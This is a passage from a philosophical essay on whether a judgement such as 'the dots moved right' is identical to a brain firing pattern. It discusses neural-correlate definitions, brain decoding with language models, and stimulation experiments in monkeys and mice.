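whereas type identity also requires $J \rightarrow N$. Researchers could therefore find a correlate of judging "right" even if type identity were false.

Redundancy makes the definition harder to apply. If any hundred cells out of a thousand would be enough, each group of a hundred seems to count as a separate correlate. Chalmers suggests treating such groups as one correlate if their activity always varies together. An identity theorist could use the same rule to choose among the many overlapping groups of cells that might be the judgement.

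The conditions matter because Chalmers doesn't expect a small piece of brain, such as the inferior temporal cortex (an area involved in recognising objects), to be conscious if it is kept active in a jar. He requires the correlation to hold only in a normally working brain, but there it must hold for any input, including unusual ones, and under limited stimulation. He leaves out brain damage because it can change how the rest of the brain uses a signal. If surgeons cut the connections leading out of an area, an experience might vanish even though the area's activity stayed the same. The area could still have been the correlate before the operation.

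Chalmers calls this limited activity the core correlate. The total correlate also includes everything else in the brain that the experience requires. Neither is an easy candidate for type identity. The core correlate could occur without the judgement, which was also the objection to the slice of cortex in a dish. The total correlate could not occur without the judgement, but it would probably involve many regions, and nobody has described one for any thought.

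Owen and Guta (2019) point out in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* that "sufficient" is also ambiguous. Chalmers means that, given the neural activity, the laws of nature guarantee the experience. He thinks any physical process may still be logically possible without consciousness, so finding a correlate in his sense would not rule out dualism.

### What comes before and after

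Researchers often look for the neural correlate of an experience by comparing trials on which people notice a stimulus with trials on which they miss the same stimulus. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that this comparison also picks up activity that leads to the experience and activity that results from it. Tom de Graaf and colleagues made the same distinction that year.

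A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can make people see a flash. They are about 15% more likely to see it if a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second is at one phase before the pulse than if it is at the opposite phase. That phase helps determine whether they see the flash, but it can't be part of seeing it, because the pulse has not happened yet.

Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, where researchers found the "Jennifer Aniston" cell, fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and otherwise stay silent. Although this makes them look like ideal correlates of seeing the picture, Aru and colleagues conclude that the firing is a consequence of seeing it and helps to store it. People still see normally from moment to moment after this region is damaged or surgically removed, but they have trouble forming memories.

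Recordings from the dot task raise the same problem. Activity that predicts the answer could be a bias present before the dots appeared, the judgement itself, or preparation for an eye movement. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence MT or LIP while monkeys judged moving dots. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their choices, even though LIP activity follows the decision closely.

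LIP may still contribute when it is working. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues silenced it on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This biased their choices at first, but the bias faded while the cells were still silent, which suggests that other areas took over. The result illustrates Chalmers's warning about damage. It also counts against identifying the judgement "right" with a pattern in LIP, since the monkeys apparently came to make the same judgements without it.

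### Does the content have to match?

For correlates of particular contents, Chalmers adds the requirement that the neural system represent the same thing as the experience. Without it, researchers might find one arbitrary state for horizontal lines and another for vertical lines, and have no basis for predicting the state for a line at an angle they had not tested.

Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, call this the matching-content doctrine and reject it. They focus on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience switches between the two every few seconds. In 1989 Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed monkeys upward-moving stripes in one eye and downward-moving stripes in the other. The activity of 22% of the MT neurons they recorded varied with the direction the monkey reported. Half of these neurons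 fired when the monkey reported their preferred direction, and the other half fired when it reported the opposite direction. In a later experiment with pictures, about 90% of the neurons recorded in parts of the temporal cortex fired only when, or just before, the monkey reported seeing their preferred picture.

Noë and Thompson accept these correlations but say that the content of a cell's activity only agrees with the content of an experience and does not match it. A photograph and a sentence might both represent birds crossing a blue sky, but only the photograph shows the exact shade of blue and the position of each bird. Researchers work out what a cell represents from its receptive field, by finding which stimuli in which part of the scene make it fire. A cell might respond to a vertical line, but a person who sees the line also sees it against a background and in a certain place relative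 to herself. Noë and Thompson add in their reply to critics, *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness* (2004), that someone who sees a thing implicitly knows that it would look different if she moved. They find it hard to understand how anything less than a whole perceiver could have such content.

They also doubt that a single cell has content on its own. Some of the cells that fired most for a particular direction while the monkeys were judging motion did not favor any direction when the monkeys only had to look at a spot.

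Jakob Hohwy and Chris Frith replied that Noë and Thompson set the standard for a match too high, since only another photograph could then match a photograph. In *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness* (2004), McLaughlin and Bartlett argue that Noë and Thompson never identify a false claim that the doctrine actually implies. Noë and Thompson agree that researchers can reasonably collect partial matches, with one system representing the line and another the background, but answer that this would not show that the systems together are sufficient for the experience.

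Chalmers also gave a general argument for expecting a match. What people are conscious of corresponds closely to what they can report and use to control their behaviour, so something in the brain must represent it for it to play that role. Noë and Thompson reply that the premise is plausible as a claim about what is available to the person, but that it doesn't settle whether any part of the brain has the same content as the person's experience.

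Their objection has less force against a neural correlate of a judgement. The viewer's judgement leaves out the colour of the dots, their spacing and the background, so its content is more like that of the sentence about the birds than that of the photograph. "Right" means right from where she is sitting, but if content depends on function, a neural state could represent that direction because its function is to guide her eyes there. An identity theorist can also treat receptive fields only as clues to content. If the judgement is a pattern across many cells, the pattern can represent what she judges even though no single cell does.

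### Sentences from brain scans

To decode brain activity, researchers give a computer examples of that activity paired with what the person was seeing or hearing, then test whether the computer can infer the content from new activity. They don't need to know in advance what each cell represents. The latest decoders produce whole sentences, which can be true or false.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos and later while they recalled them. Other people had written 20 captions for each video. A language model converted the captions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and Horikawa fitted linear models to predict those numbers from brain activity. For a new video, the procedure started from a meaningless placeholder, repeatedly used a second language model to propose changes to the wording, and kept the versions whose numbers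 best matched those predicted from the scan. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a readable description.

The descriptions picked out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. For recalled videos, accuracy reached nearly 40% in the people for whom the method worked best. Removing the brain's language areas from the analysis hardly affected the results. Shuffling the words of a description made it a worse match for the video, so the decoder had captured something about who did what to whom as well as which things were in the scene.

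Horikawa's videos came from the web and mostly showed typical scenes, so the method might fail on an unusual one, such as a man biting a dog. Someone who sees that happen judges that a man is biting a dog, but a decoder that relied on what usually happens could produce "a dog is biting a man", which has the same words but expresses a different judgement. The descriptions also depend on the captions and the language models. Horikawa therefore calls the method an "interpretive interface" and not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind.

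The scans also can't show which neurons were firing, because a vast number of firing patterns could produce the same scan. Horikawa averaged five repetitions for most tests, though the method also worked to some extent on single trials.

An earlier decoder, built by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues, generated text from brain scans of people listening to stories. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a decoder trained on one person could not decode another. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) adapted existing decoders to work with a new person. They trained the decoders on ten hours of scans of people listening to stories. They then scanned the new person during stories or silent films that the others had also heard or seen, and fitted a linear model that predicted the others' brain activity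 from the new person's. With this model, they could convert the new person's later scans into a form the decoders could use.

Tang and Huth tested the method on each of three people, using the other two as references. The decoded text was more similar to the test story than expected by chance, by 9.2 standard deviations after 70 minutes of shared stories and 8.3 after 70 minutes of silent films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data reached 15.3, so the borrowed decoders scored 60% and 54% as high. Tang and Huth published a fuller version in *Current Biology* in 2025. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, reports that the improved decoder needs about an hour of training instead of 16.

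More recently, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) describes a decoder that uses the same procedure for speakers of different languages, after a first step fitted separately to each person. Like Haxby's alignment of brain activity in people watching a film, such methods suggest that different people's brain activity is systematically related, not that they have the same firing pattern.

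A good score can also be misleading. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected brain scans to a language model that chose the right text out of 100 about 43% of the time. When they replaced the scans with zeros, the score was nearly the same, because it came from what the model had already learned about language. Horikawa's accuracy is harder to explain this way, because the scan was the procedure's only information about which video the person had watched. With zeros in place of scans, the procedure would have had no basis for describing one video differently from another.

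### Information the brain might not use

Even a decoder that relies on brain activity may use information that the brain doesn't use. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein made this argument in 2019 against what they called the decoder's dictum, the idea that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

Two neurons on opposite sides of the brain might always be in the same state, active or silent, when the dots move right, and in opposite states when the dots move left. If each neuron is active half the time whichever way the dots move, neither reveals the direction by itself, but a decoder that reads both can work it out perfectly. The brain can't use this information, however, if none of its cells receives signals that depend on both neurons.

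Real brains may contain similar cases. In 2007 Mark Williams and colleagues asked people to categorise shapes they saw only briefly. A decoder could distinguish the categories using activity in early visual areas or in the lateral occipital cortex, which is important for recognising objects. Patterns in the lateral occipital cortex carried more information on trials when people answered correctly, but patterns in the early areas did not. This suggests that the decodable information in the early areas did not determine people's answers.

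Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend checking whether a decoder's results predict behaviour. A simple decoder divides the space of firing patterns in two, with one answer on each side of the boundary. If its weights are $w$ and its threshold is $b$, the distance of a pattern $x$ from the boundary is

$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x-b|}{\|w\|}.$$

In the two-neuron brain described earlier, the patterns on day 1 were (10, 2) for a dog and (8, 5) for a cat, and the weights were 1 and −1. With a threshold of zero, the dog pattern is $8/\sqrt2\approx5.7$ from the boundary and the cat pattern is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.1$ from it. If the brain uses the same boundary, its owner should be quicker to judge that a dog is an animal than that a cat is. In 2014 Thomas Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that people asked whether pictures showed living things tended to answer faster when the patterns were farther from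 the boundary.

Such a finding makes it more likely that the brain uses the information, but it is still a correlation. An area that only receives a copy of the decision signal might predict reaction times just as well as the area that makes the decision.

### Seeing, imagining and judging

Horikawa trained the decoder on people watching videos, but it also worked when they recalled the videos. Similar content evidently produces similar activity during watching and recall, and recordings from single neurons support this. In 2000 Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried recorded from epilepsy patients who looked at pictures and then imagined them. Of the neurons that responded selectively during both viewing and imagining, 88% had the same preferences in both.

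In a study released in 2024, Varun Wadia and colleagues examined the code in more detail by recording from the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where many cells respond to objects. Researchers can describe each object by its position in a space of visual features. About 80% of the visually responsive neurons fired more the further an object lay along a particular direction in that space. About 40% of these neurons followed the same rule when patients imagined objects as when they saw them.

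The more closely the two codes agree, the less we can learn from them about judging. The viewer can imagine dots moving right while knowing that the screen is blank. If the same pattern occurs when she sees the dots and when she imagines them, it may carry the content "moving right", but she can have the pattern without judging that anything is moving. Something else must distinguish judging from imagining, perhaps neurons that do not take part in imagining, the strength of the activity or a signal from another area.

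There is some evidence that the strength of visual activity affects whether people judge something to be real. In 2025 Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues asked people to look for faint stripes in visual noise while imagining stripes. People were more likely to report real stripes when the imagined ones had the same orientation as the ones they were looking for. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, part of the ventral temporal cortex, was stronger when they judged that the stripes were real, even when there were none. Activity in the insula and the frontal cortex also differed according to the judgement. One explanation is that the brain treats visual activity as a sign of something real when its strength passes a threshold. On that account, a pattern in the visual cortex becomes part of a judgement only because of how another area responds to it.

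### Changing a monkey's mind about the dots

In 1989 William Newsome, Kenneth Britten and Anthony Movshon compared how well a monkey and a single neuron in its area MT could distinguish two directions of motion. They showed the monkey dots in the part of the scene the neuron responded to, moving either in the neuron's preferred direction or in the opposite one.

They measured a neuron's performance by how often a spike count from a preferred-direction trial would be higher than one from an opposite-direction trial. If the counts average 9 and 6 and vary as in the Poisson model, someone who always guessed that the higher count came from the preferred direction would be right about 78% of the time. By this measure, most of the neurons did as well as the monkey or better. This was surprising, because the monkey had many such neurons to draw on. Part of the explanation is that neighbouring neurons'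 responses tend to vary together, so combining them removes less noise than if they varied independently.

Britten, Newsome and colleagues then asked in 1996 whether a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the display didn't favor either direction. Their measure, choice probability, compares a random trial on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction with a random trial on which it chose the other. It is the chance that the first trial has the higher spike count. Suppose the counts were 9, 7 and 5 on trials of the first kind and 8, 6 and 4 on trials of the second kind. The first kind has the higher count in 6 of the 9 pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A neuron whose firing was unrelated to the choice would score 0.5, and the recorded neurons averaged about 0.55.

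An MT neuron's firing is therefore only weakly related to what the monkey decides, and even this relation need not mean that the neuron influences the decision. In 2009, Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming found evidence, in a different visual task, that such a relation arises partly because signals about the decision travel back to the visual cortex.

Stimulation can show which way the influence runs. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome placed an electrode among neighbouring MT cells that preferred similar directions. On half the trials, they passed a weak current through it while the monkey watched the dots. The monkeys got their usual reward for reporting the direction of the dots, so they had nothing to gain from following the current.

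The current nevertheless made them choose the cells' preferred direction more often. In a larger set of 139 experiments, which the team published in 1992, it had a significant effect in 89, and in 86 of those it pushed choices towards the preferred direction. The effect was much like that of adding more dots moving that way. To see how this works, let $c$ be the percentage of dots moving right, with negative numbers for left, and suppose that

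$$P(\text{"right"})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.1c+s)}},$$

where $s$ is 0 without the current and 1 with it (the numbers are invented). With no net motion, the current raises the chance of "right" from 50% to 73%, exactly as if another 10% of the dots had moved right. When half the dots move left, it raises the chance only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

The current therefore seems to have supplied evidence for a judgement rather than the judgement itself. A later experiment with eight possible directions supports this. Salzman and Newsome found that when the dots and the current favoured very different directions, the monkeys tended to choose one or the other, not a direction in between. Something must have selected between the two directions, probably outside the stimulated cells.

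Monkeys can't tell us whether they saw the dots move differently or merely felt inclined to answer differently, but people can tell us more. In 2011 Andreas Rauschecker and colleagues stimulated the human counterpart of MT in three patients with implanted electrodes, which produced illusions of motion. A patient who knows about the electrodes could see something move without judging that anything is moving. So even if activity in this area is sufficient, in a working brain, for an experience of motion, it might not be sufficient for the judgement.

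Chalmers suggests also stimulating an area later in the processing pathway. If that produces the same state without the usual activity in the earlier area, the earlier area is probably not the correlate. In 2006, Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen stimulated LIP and found small effects on the monkeys' choices and how quickly they made them. So activity in MT isn't the only thing that can alter the choice. But the current in LIP may have altered only the monkeys' readiness to look in a certain direction.

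### Stimulating chosen cells with light

An electric current activates whatever cells are near the electrode. Researchers can now activate individual cells of their choice by making them sensitive to light and aiming lasers at them, and can use calcium imaging to see how the surrounding cells respond. This comes much closer to creating a particular firing pattern.

In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues studied mice that had learned to lick for stripes of one orientation and not for stripes of another. They found cells in the visual cortex that responded most strongly to each orientation, then activated one group or the other. The mice responded as they had learned to respond to that group's orientation. Roughly 20 cells could be enough, and fewer were needed in a deeper layer of the cortex than in one nearer the surface.

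When the researchers stimulated enough cells with the same preference, activity spread to many others that shared it. The resulting pattern resembled the one that real stripes produced, and it predicted what the mouse would do. Since the 20 or so stimulated cells triggered this wider pattern, the wider pattern is a better candidate than their activity alone for the mouse's judgement about the stripes, if any firing pattern was that judgement.

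In 2020, Henry Dalgleish and colleagues tried to find the smallest number of active cells a mouse could detect. They stimulated cells in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and rewarded mice for licking when they noticed the stimulation. The mice began to respond when about 14 cells were active, and adding cells beyond about 37 made no difference. Activating the chosen cells also reduced the activity of their neighbours, so the mice were detecting a small signal against a general reduction in firing.

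These numbers are lower limits for detecting activity, not for having a thought with a particular content. Dalgleish and colleagues trained the mice to lick when they noticed the stimulation, and the number of active cells the mice needed to notice it changed with learning. On theories that connect content with learned functions, the activity may have come to represent "lick now" because of the training. Before training, activity in the same 14 cells might not have represented that.

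### Sufficient for what?

The stimulation experiments show that, in a trained animal with an otherwise intact brain, activity in certain cells is sufficient to make a certain choice more likely. But that activity may be only an early cause of the judgement, just as pressing a doorbell is sufficient to make the bell ring in a house with working wiring but is not itself the ringing.

Researchers could try to rule this out by blocking everything that the stimulated cells normally affect. But if the judgement disappeared, they would not know whether the later activity they had blocked was the judgement itself or something the judgement needed. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* argues that recording, inhibition, stimulation, and inhibition combined with stimulation all fail to distinguish what merely correlates with consciousness from what constitutes it.

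Researchers can still rule out candidates, which narrows down where the judgement might be and how much detail in the firing pattern matters. If a monkey goes on judging "right" without LIP, the judgement is not a pattern in LIP. If the same MT activity goes with "right" on one trial and "left" on the next, that activity is not the judgement either. But when several stages of processing remain and always occur together in a working brain, the choice between them depends partly on what we mean by "judging". The first stage might be weighing the evidence, the second settling on an answer and the third remembering it.

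### Playing back the firing

In 2022, Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum described a thought experiment that removes these practical limits. Suppose a device records every spike in a person's brain during an experience, then replays the recording by making each neuron fire exactly as it did before. Now suppose the neurons can no longer affect one another. The firing stays the same because the device supplies every spike. Gidon and his colleagues use the example to question whether firing alone can produce consciousness.

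We can ask the same question about the viewer's judgement. If judging "right" is nothing more than having certain neurons fire at certain times, she judges "right" during the playback. An identity theorist could accept this, but it has strange consequences. Since the neurons no longer interact, she should still judge "right" if someone moved them to different cities, provided each kept firing on schedule. Arnold Zuboff made much the same point with a story in 1981. She should also judge "right" if the same spikes occurred by chance instead of coming from a recording.

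A more attractive answer is that the judgement was a process in which neurons made one another fire. Place and Smart spoke of brain processes, and their view allows these to include the causal connections between spikes. On this answer, the judgement is still physical and in the brain, but judging "right" is not the same property as having a firing pattern, if a pattern consists only of which neurons fire, how much and when. A defender of token identity can still say that the original burst was a judgement and the replayed one is not, because the two bursts have different causes and effects.

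The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system. Suppose two cells each copy what the other did a moment ago. If the first is firing now, the second must have been firing just before. If a device drives both cells instead, their firing may be identical, but the state of one no longer constrains the state of the other. The theory implies that the experience disappears when these causal connections do. It also implies that a silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it could have fired, so disabling it might change the experience without changing any spikes. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. It is also a theory of experience, and does not explain what makes a state a judgement that something is true.

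A functionalist will say there is no judgement during the playback, because nothing plays the judgement's role. The neurons that fired when she made up her mind no longer cause her to remember the answer or to say "right". The device may make her say it, but only by replaying the spikes that control her mouth.

The functionalist's answer is less clear if the neurons are still connected and the device would act only to correct a neuron that departed from the recording. Suppose the viewer's brain happens to repeat the earlier firing without any correction, so every spike has its normal causes and effects. If the dots had moved left, the device would still have forced her brain through the pattern for "right". A functionalist who defines the judgement by what would have happened with other dots has to say that she isn't judging, even though the device never acted, while one who looks only at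 what actually causes what can say that she is. Structural identity theorists face the same choice, because on their view her pattern counts as "right" partly because of the patterns her brain would have produced for other directions.
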